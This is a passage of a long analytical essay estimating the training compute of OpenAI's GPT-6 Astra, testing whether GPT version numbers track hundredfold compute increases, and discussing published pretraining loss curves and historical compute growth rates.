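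Thompson dates the end of GPT-5.5's training to March 2026, when the site had about 100,000 GPUs. In 90 days at 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, half of them would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times GPT-4's total, and all of them would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 37 times. GPT-5.5 may therefore have used more training compute than GPT-4.5, for which the middle estimate is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the length of the run and OpenAI's share of the site are guesses.

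### What the 100,000 GPUs were for

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrained model and whether OpenAI would give its size or architecture. Brockman declined to discuss internal details but said, "this is the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". He did not say whether he meant pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. He also said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, which could include a lot of work after pretraining.

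Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports from OpenAI's briefing for journalists that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, described Astra as the company's largest training run and its first model pretrained on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate. The article paraphrases Clark and prints "DBUs", almost certainly a slip for GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* also reports more than 100,000 GPUs and places them at the Texas site. The chip count therefore refers to pretraining, though the only evidence for this is Clark's paraphrased remark. None of these accounts gives a number for reinforcement learning.

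Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure in a post on X: "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) interprets this in its text as server racks. But each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, about 18 times as many as the whole Abilene site. The figure must refer to GPUs, as in the article's headline.

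OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no chip count, model size or compute total. Searches up to November 2026 found no outside estimate of Astra's training compute, from Epoch AI or anyone else. Epoch AI has measured the model's abilities, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 166 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. As with other reasoning models, Astra's training compute can't be calculated from these scores.

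### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation from the hardware is still possible. Epoch AI credits the finished Abilene site with 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. Divided among 400,000 GPUs, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ each, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of these chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

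This is 37 times Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips would be twice as fast and the ratio would be 74.

Only the type and approximate number of chips come from OpenAI and Nvidia. The duration, utilisation and number format are assumptions, and the table shows how much they affect the compute estimate.

| Duration and utilisation | 16-bit (10²⁶ FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 | 8-bit (10²⁶ FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 |
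|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 30% | 3.9 | 19 | 7.8 | 37 |
| 90 days, 30% | 5.8 | 28 | 11.7 | 56 |
| 90 days, 40% | 7.8 | 37 | 15.6 | 74 |
| 120 days, 40% | 10.4 | 49 | 20.7 | 99 |
| 120 days, 50% | 13.0 | 62 | 25.9 | 123 |
| 180 days, 50% | 19.4 | 93 | 38.9 | 185 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. Few runs use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, so an actual run would probably fall between the two halves of the table. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. If Astra's total were 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ratio of its compute to GPT-4's could be anywhere from 18 to 95 across Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4.

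"More than 100,000" is also a minimum. If OpenAI used 120,000 GPUs, every figure in the table would be a fifth higher. A much larger number is unlikely, since Brockman and Huang were both advertising the size of the run and would presumably have quoted the larger number.

### How long the run lasted

The Argentine news site Infobae reports, without naming a source for either figure, that the training took 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. The cost appears to be calculated from the duration, so it is not separate evidence for the duration. Renting 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2.50 an hour each, the lowest price Infobae assumes, costs $540 million, and renting them for 120 days at $3.50, the highest price it assumes, costs just over $1 billion.

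Thompson gives a longer period, also without a source, in which training started around January 2026 and pretraining ended around July. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have used more than 100,000 GPUs in Abilene for all six months, because the site had only two working buildings until about late May and OpenAI was also training GPT-5.5 there for the first part of the year. If Astra's run did begin in January, it probably began on fewer chips or partly at another site.

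Sam Altman said on 12 March that OpenAI was using the first Abilene site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. Thompson takes this to be GPT-6, but it could just as well have been GPT-5.5.

Astra's pretraining had presumably finished by 1 August, when OpenAI said that an internal version had produced new results in mathematics. If the run started in earnest after GPT-5.5's training ended, there were about four months available, so a length of 90 to 120 days is plausible. This estimate depends on Thompson's date for the end of GPT-5.5's training.

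Reinforcement learning perhaps adds only a little to the total. If the same 100,000 GPUs spent 30 days on it at 10% utilisation, they would perform 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That is three times GPT-4's training compute, but it would raise the 90-day estimate for Astra by only 8%. Thompson's dates leave even less time, since by his account OpenAI paused reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August and released the model less than a week later. However, OpenAI could have started reinforcement learning on an unfinished version of the model, or used other chips.

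OpenAI also said that earlier models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to run those models, just as it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and this was almost certainly right. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 in 30 days and pass the highest 16-bit estimate, 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 65 days. If the run lasted 90 days, Astra's total would be three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

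The comparison would change if OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 8-bit arithmetic and Astra in 16-bit, but the reverse is more likely because developers have been moving to shorter formats. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest training run also supports the forecast. "Largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than FLOP, but a run with more chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, would have to be very short to use fewer FLOP than earlier runs.

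Astra's price is consistent with a bigger model. At launch, OpenAI charged developers $50 per million output tokens, five times GPT-5's price and a third of GPT-4.5's. Newer hardware has made large models cheaper to run, so Astra could be at least as large as GPT-4.5 despite the lower price. Prices also depend on competition and how much profit OpenAI wants to make.

Epoch AI was less clearly right about the reason, that post-training would run out of easy gains. Clark's remarks at the briefing were mostly about pretraining. He said that OpenAI's tests during pretraining pointed to a larger gain from Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. Post-training may also have grown a great deal, but OpenAI has given no figures that would show this. The outcome fits Bob McGrew's suggestion in 2025 that pretraining was on hold until reasoning caught up.

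### How far Astra falls short of the convention

Under the convention, GPT-6 would have used about 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's total. The 90-day estimate for Astra is smaller than that by a factor of 270. With 8-bit arithmetic the factor is 135, and in the most generous case in the table it is 54.

Only extreme assumptions bring Astra much closer to the hundredfold convention, and they still leave it short. If OpenAI had used 200,000 GPUs, as many as the first four buildings in Abilene hold, for 180 days at 50% utilisation and entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, Astra would have used 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still short by a factor of 27. Using the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 lowers the target, but the gap is still about tenfold. The third and fourth buildings also opened too late for such a run.

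OpenAI could not have trained a GPT-6 with 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. At 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, training would take about 67 years on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 17 years on the whole Abilene site. It would cost between $146 billion and $204 billion at Infobae's rental prices, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the entire site at $31.2 billion. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve the training time and rental cost, but the run would still cost far more than OpenAI could afford for one model.

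By compute alone, Astra is closer to the GPT-5 that the convention called for than to a GPT-6. On the convention's scale, 37 times GPT-4's compute corresponds to about GPT-4.8, and 74 times to about GPT-4.9. The full range in the table runs from GPT-4.6 to GPT-5.1, which includes Transformer's round figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for a GPT-5 that kept to the trend. OpenAI may therefore have trained a model with about a hundred times GPT-4's compute roughly three and a half years after GPT-4's release, when it had already used the name GPT-5.

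OpenAI does not seem to have chosen the number 6 because of the model's training compute. OpenAI was already testing the model on 1 August, when The Information reported, in a passage Thompson quotes, that the company had yet to decide between GPT-6 and a name in the GPT-5 series such as GPT-5.7. Pretraining was probably complete by then, so almost all of the training compute was fixed before OpenAI chose the name.

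### The models after Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, at its developer conference a few weeks after Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems. Less than two months later, on 17 November 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports.

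Reports on GPT-6.2 give prices and test scores but no chip count or training compute. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 points on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The average cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00, and OpenAI cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%.

GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, with better results at a lower price. This suggests that it is more likely to be the same base model with further post-training, or a smaller model distilled from it, than the product of a new and larger pretraining run. A new run is still possible, because OpenAI could have started one in Abilene as soon as Astra's pretraining ended. Thompson lists a second internal name, Bel, for an expected later version of GPT-6, but nothing connects it to GPT-6.2. If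 the convention applied literally to decimals, a step of 0.2 would mean 2.5 times as much compute, but there is no sign that OpenAI intends them that way.

OpenAI's next training run may be larger. In the same post on X, Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Infobae interprets this as the size of that run but gives no date, while PC Gamer describes only hardware for whatever comes after Astra. The number matches the Abilene site at full size, so Huang may have been describing the finished site. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene reached full size around the beginning of November 2026.

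If OpenAI devoted all 400,000 GPUs to one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would use 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 150 times GPT-4's training compute. The total would double in 8-bit arithmetic. During those three months, OpenAI would have to serve its users and run its experiments on chips at other sites.

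## How a generation came to mean a hundredfold

OpenAI had fixed most of Astra's training compute before it settled on the number 6, so by 2026 the company was not using the hundredfold convention to name its models. Whether it ever did depends on who stated the convention, when, and which quantity they meant.

### The dated statements

The hundredfold ratio predates its use as a rule. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's several thousand petaflop/s-days with "tens" for GPT-2, roughly a hundredfold step, but they made no claim about future models. In March 2023, Anthropic put the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at 250 times and the next one at another 50, and it didn't suggest a usual size either.

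Patel and Wong seem to have been the first to describe a hundredfold increase as a target, when they said in July 2023 that OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4. An earlier post or talk may well exist. Their remark is second-hand, covers only one generational step, and was published almost a year after GPT-4 finished training.

Forecasters then began to measure future growth against these past increases. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting very fast progress in AI. He estimated that training compute grew by about two orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by one and a half to two from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and asked what another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 would bring. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that by 2030 developers could probably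 train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, using about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

In September 2024 Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, showed a slide that placed a future model called "GPT Next" after GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a steeply rising curve. According to press reports, he said it would improve nearly a hundredfold.

Andrej Karpathy stated the rule most exactly on 27 February 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5. In a post on X, he wrote that each 0.5 in the version number is roughly ten times more pretraining compute. He had looked forward to the model for about two years because he wanted to see what a bigger pretraining run adds by itself. He also recalled how hard it had been to find clear examples of improvement in the previous half-step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Karpathy's second period at OpenAI had ended in early 2024, so he may have been repeating the company's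 own usage.

OpenAI staff describe their own practice in only one statement, from a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 in April 2025. One speaker says that "we" had "kind of used" the "convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Excerpts from the automatic transcript don't name the speaker, who could be Sam Altman, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian or Daniel Selsam. GPT-5 had already broken the convention by September 2025, when Epoch AI described it as OpenAI's past practice.

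### A rule, or a pattern people noticed later?

If OpenAI followed the rule in advance, its plans from before each training run would have tied the model's number to a compute target, and it would not have given that number to a model that missed the target. If people only noticed the pattern later, it should fit the models that existed when they described it and fit later models less well.

OpenAI had no hundredfold rule in 2019, since GPT-2 used only 7 to 52 times as much compute as GPT-1. Patel and Wong's remark is some evidence that OpenAI had a hundredfold target for GPT-4. But one such target doesn't establish a rule about names, because a company that wants a large jump may aim for a round multiple anyway.

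GPT-4.5 is the best test of whether the hundredfold convention was a binding rule. The team described a goal of a tenfold increase, which fits the name GPT-4.5 under such a rule. But OpenAI reportedly planned to call the same model GPT-5, even though its clusters were far too small for a hundredfold step. If so, the rule wasn't binding, and in February 2025 the convention served mainly to explain why the model was called GPT-4.5 instead.

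The later record also looks more like a pattern. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were both near a hundredfold, but they were complete before the first known statement of the convention. GPT-5 and GPT-6 do not fit it. GPT-4.5 does, but Karpathy stated the half-number rule on the day of its release and the team spoke six weeks later, so neither statement was a prediction.

OpenAI's engineers probably thought in hundredfold steps when they planned large runs, from GPT-4 onwards if Patel and Wong are right. "Kind of used" fairly describes a shorthand like this, which the company never had to apply to its product names. A GPT-4.5 planning document that gave both a name and a compute target would settle the question if it dated from before May 2024, when the run probably began.

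### A hundred times what?

The size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 depends on the measure. Epoch AI's central estimate is that GPT-4 used 67 times as much raw training compute as GPT-3. If the leaked design is right, GPT-4 had about 10 times as many total parameters but only 1.6 times as many active ones. Since GPT-2, only the step to GPT-3 has multiplied parameters by a hundred.

Effective compute gives a much larger ratio, because it also counts better methods. To calculate it, one needs a yearly rate of algorithmic progress and a length of time. A common assumption, used in the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, is that developers need four times less compute each year to reach the same result. About 2.2 years passed between the GPT-3 paper and the end of GPT-4's training, so the calculation is

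67 × 4^2.2 = 67 × 21 ≈ 1,400

The table shows the same calculation for other rates. Aschenbrenner assumed half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. A sceptical figure is 1.5 times a year.

| Gain in efficiency per year | GPT-4 / GPT-3, to the end of training (2.2 years) | GPT-4 / GPT-3, to release (2.8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw compute) | 67 | 67 |
| 1.5 times | 160 | 210 |
| 3.2 times | 840 | 1,700 |
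| 4 times | 1,400 | 3,200 |

The middle column is the better guide because the seven months of testing after the training run did not make GPT-4's pretraining more efficient. The yearly rate affects the result far more than the dates do.

The case for the low rate is that many improvements stop helping when models get much larger. Some help only with particular skills, and others depend on special data that runs out when a model needs more text, though a mixture of experts does seem to keep helping in large models. Researchers can also misjudge a gain if they measure the loss partway through training, as Kaplan's group did, because an early advantage can vanish by the end of the run. Progress is therefore much harder to measure across several orders of magnitude of compute than between two small models.

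The choice between raw and effective compute also affects how one reads the later names. About four years passed between the end of GPT-4's training and the end of Astra's pretraining. If methods improved fourfold a year, they would have improved 256-fold in that time, and the 90-day estimate of 37 times GPT-4's raw compute becomes about 9,500 times its effective compute. That is close to the 10,000 times that two generations require, so one could argue that the number 6 fits Astra after all.

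But the same unit has to apply to the earlier models too. Measured in effective compute at fourfold a year, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth 1.6 generations, which would make GPT-4 something like a GPT-4.6. At 1.5 times a year, that step was worth about the right amount, 1.1 generations, but Astra is then only about 190 times GPT-4, or roughly a GPT-5.1. No constant rate makes both names fit a hundredfold unit. Some forecasters define a generation as a 500-fold increase in effective compute. With that definition, a rate between these two fits GPT-4's name, but Astra still falls short of a 6.

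Speakers often switch between quantities without saying so. Karpathy specified pretraining compute. Aschenbrenner gave separate rates for compute and algorithms but then added them together, so a reader who remembers only the total may take it for raw compute. Mark Chen of OpenAI spoke of an order of magnitude of compute and efficiency together, and GPT-4.5's system card mentioned a tenfold gain in efficiency where most people expected a figure for compute. Nagasaki's hundredfold improvement had no stated unit.

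This confusion could have affected GPT-4.5's name. Ten times GPT-4's raw compute is half a generation, which gives 4.5, but the effective increase of about 160 times is slightly more than a full generation. People inside OpenAI could have agreed on the size of the run and still disagreed about whether to call it GPT-5, though nobody has reported that this was the reason for the change.

### Do equal multiples bring equal gains?

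A convention based on multiples is useful only if each multiple brings about the same improvement. The scaling laws suggest that it does, at least for loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The data allow a partial test of this. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on shared limits tied to loss.

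The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. To calculate it, the tester gives the model the start of a text, notes the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The score is the average over every token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

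GPT-3.5 scored 0.986, GPT-4 0.913 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, according to press reports of the chart. The typical (geometric average) probability that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki links these seemingly small differences to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning well, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

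GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on the chart, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The table compares the main steps with the convention. Two of its values, marked as rough, come from a trend line that METR fitted to OpenAI's data. After February 2026 that line falls by 0.156 a year, or about 0.09 between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2. That leaves about 0.06 of the fall since GPT-4 for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is roughly the same, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly.

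| Step | Compute ratio under the convention | Estimated compute ratio | Fall in log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 10 | about 8 | 0.073 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 10–15 | 0.06 (rough) |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 250 | unknown | close to 0 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | 100 | 1.5–3 | close to 0 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 | 25 | unknown | 0.09 (rough) |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 | 25,000 | 37–74 | 0.152 |

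The last row uses the 90-day estimates for GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that GPT-6.2's base model took as much compute to train. The estimate for GPT-5.5 assumes a 90-day run on half or all of the Abilene site as it was at the time.

Version numbers are clearly a poor guide to loss. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a version increase of 1.2, but fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an increase of only 0.5. Estimated compute is a better guide. For each tenfold increase in estimated compute, log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 0.05 to 0.06 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 0.08 to 0.10 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. The compute estimates are uncertain enough that the true rate could be the same in all three cases.

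The results are also close to the predictions of the old formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. For the eightfold step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the formula predicts a fall of 10%, and the actual fall was 7%. For the 37-fold step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, it predicts 17%, which is what OpenAI measured.

That second match is probably luck, because the formula describes raw compute with fixed methods, and OpenAI improved its methods for four years between the two models. With the effective ratio of 9,500, the formula predicts that the loss falls 37% to 0.58, far below the actual 0.761. One possible reason is that methods improved much more slowly than fourfold a year, at least for predicting this text. The loss may also be nearing its floor, where progress slows, or the scores of the older and newer models may not be fully comparable.

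So the data are compatible with the idea that equal multiples of raw compute bring equal gains, but they are weak evidence for it, because OpenAI plotted the losses against dates and the compute ratios are outside estimates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would test the idea directly.

### The flat years and the bend in 2026

The lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is the best evidence yet that GPT-5 didn't need a much larger pretraining run. If the loss falls by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold increase would have lowered it by 0.16, which would almost certainly be visible on a chart. OpenAI's competitors weren't making hundredfold jumps either. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A threefold increase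 would lower the loss by about 0.04.

The models still became much more capable in that period. Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many benchmarks, GPT-4 led for about a year and the reasoning model o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The name GPT-5 reflected a real gain in ability, but little of it came from pretraining. Most came from reasoning and other post-training, which a base model's loss does not include.

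Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an article for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

This acceleration could have happened without each FLOP becoming more valuable. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while research continued and chips piled up. Once it fixed pretraining, it could apply two years of improvements and use the spare compute within a few months. Greg Brockman's description of the GPT-5.5 base model fits this account. gw estimates that five to six months passed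 between that model and GPT-6.2, enough for a few overlapping runs of three to four months each. If this is right, the bend comes from the timing of the runs, and a chart against compute might be close to a straight line.

gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks Cotra, Denain and Cunningham should have included it. Pachocki's own account is fairly close. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work, although he says that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. None of these explanations separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

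### Problems with the loss series

The series has no values for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so it can't test the convention on the two steps that came closest to a hundredfold. Pachocki explains in a footnote that, because of what OpenAI trained those models on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. He thinks general text would allow a fairer comparison with modern models, but he chose code because OpenAI relies on that measure most today.

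The test set is code from inside OpenAI, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Private code is useful for testing because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. In the April 2025 conversation, the GPT-4.5 team called it the best test of this kind they had and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the company's code.

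The disadvantage is that a developer's models can get better at predicting code without improving as much at everything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, part of the fall would come from training that more closely resembles the test. There are no public figures for the mix, so the size of this effect is unknown.

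### The tokenizer

Another problem is how a model cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then about 200,000 starting with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually divides a text into fewer, longer tokens. Each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

Suppose the new vocabulary needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.913 / 0.95 = 0.961, and a newer model that also scored 0.913 would be 5% better. The change in vocabulary could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and made the later bend look sharper than it was. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. But if all the 2026 models use the same vocabulary, the change can't explain the fall during that year.

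Taylor and McCoy, who designed a benchmark that adjusts for the tokenizer, point out that differences between tokenizers affect comparisons systematically, so averaging over more text does not remove the effect. One solution is to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, so the result no longer depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

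### What loss leaves out

Loss also does not capture anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pachocki likewise concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its log-perplexity unchanged.

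He adds that nobody knows the floor for this dataset. As the loss approaches it, equal multiples of compute will bring ever smaller falls, but Pachocki expects each of these to correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. If the floor were 0.5, the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 15% of the avoidable loss, and the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 37%. If the floor were 0, the figures would be 7% and 17%. Whether two steps brought "equal gains" therefore depends on whether one measures the loss itself or its distance from an unknown floor.

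PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, supported the publication but warned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft's score can be compared with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set and the two companies' models have the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That score is also consistent with METR's trend line, which passes through about 0.82 in the summer of 2026.

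### Toby Ord's doubt

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the returns to AI scaling, raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, so a few files that happen to suit a new model could noticeably change its average. The tokenizer and the mix of training data could also distort the shape.

Others think an artefact is possible but unlikely. A small test set mostly adds random error to the level of the scores, and much of that error cancels when models are compared, because they are all tested on the same text. Chance would also have to favour one new model after another to produce a steady fall. Microsoft's result doesn't answer Ord, because it comes from the same test set and would share any flaw in it. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published alongside OpenAI's, is a better check. Loss falls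 over time in both, so the general decline is not peculiar to OpenAI's code.

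## Why the first jump was quick and the later ones slow

GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. Yet the longer interval probably brought the smaller increase in training compute. Because the steps differ in both size and length, it helps to convert each one into a yearly growth rate:

growth per year = (compute ratio)^(12 / months)

A hundredfold increase in 15.5 months, for example, is 100^(12/15.5), or about 35 times a year.

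### Growth rates for each step

| Step | Compute ratio | Months between releases | Growth per year | Months between ends of training | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 100–165 | 15.5 | 35–52 | unknown | unknown |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 | 33.5 | 4.5 | over 26 | under 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10–15 | 23.5 | 3.2–4.0 | about 25 | 3.0–3.7 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 3–6 | 18 | 2.1–3.3 | about 22 | 1.8–2.7 |
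| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 37–74 | 41.5 | 2.8–3.5 | about 47 | 2.5–3.0 |

The Astra rows are illustrative and assume a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs, with 16-bit arithmetic at the low end of each range and 8-bit arithmetic at the high end. GPT-5 has no row because we have no usable FLOP estimate for it.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was unusually fast whichever estimate of GPT-2's compute is right. Even the lowest ratio between the two, 73, means compute grew 28-fold a year. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-1 avoids the need for a GPT-2 estimate, since OpenAI published compute totals for both. Training compute rose about 3,800-fold in the two years between them, or about 62-fold a year.

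The choice of dates matters more for the later steps. GPT-4's seven months of testing lengthen the interval before its release and shorten the one after it. In *37*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) raised this problem with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who answered that Epoch AI dates models by their release because outsiders often don't know when training began. Sevilla expected the models that companies were still testing to be two or even four times larger than those already released.

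### The usual rate

Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 to 3.3 years. It found similar rates in several groups of models released up to May 2024. Compute for all notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010. Compute for frontier models, those among the ten largest at their release, grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period but 4.2 times a year after 2018. Compute for OpenAI's largest models grew about 5 times a year from August 2017, with a 90% interval of 3 to 10.

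By this standard, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was ordinary. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-3's level would give 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth would give 3 × 10²⁵. The central estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is between the two.

This check is partly circular, because GPT-4 is one of the models behind the trend. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. A forecaster using those rates in 2020 would have predicted between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range is still close enough to GPT-4's compute to show that the increase from GPT-3 was not unusual.

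The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by contrast, was 7 to 13 times faster than the usual rate.

### Catching up with the frontier

GPT-2's training run was small for its time. DeepMind's Go-playing systems had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, more than 50 times Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on 128 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Google had already trained a model called NASv3 on 800 GPUs in 2016, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

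OpenAI could therefore multiply its compute many times over just by using a larger share of existing chips, without waiting for anyone to build more or faster ones.

At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest training runs would have grown 6- to 8-fold in the 15.5 months between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the whole jump was 165-fold, the remaining factor of roughly 21 to 28 came from catching up with the frontier. By this rough estimate, a frontier language model in February 2019 would have used about 4 × 10²² to 5 × 10²² FLOP, while GPT-2 used about 2 × 10²¹.

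Training compute for other developers' language models also grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as for AI models in general. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, though the 90% interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021.

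Compute growth had also slowed earlier, around 2018, among frontier models of all kinds. Epoch AI suggests that the field had until then been in a "compute overhang", in which experiments were small compared with the hardware available. Developers could therefore scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the GPT series well, since GPT-2 used less than 10²² FLOP and GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³.

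Spare hardware made a fast jump possible, and the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues gave OpenAI a reason to pay for one. The laws, published four months before GPT-3, predicted that a much larger model would have a lower loss.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

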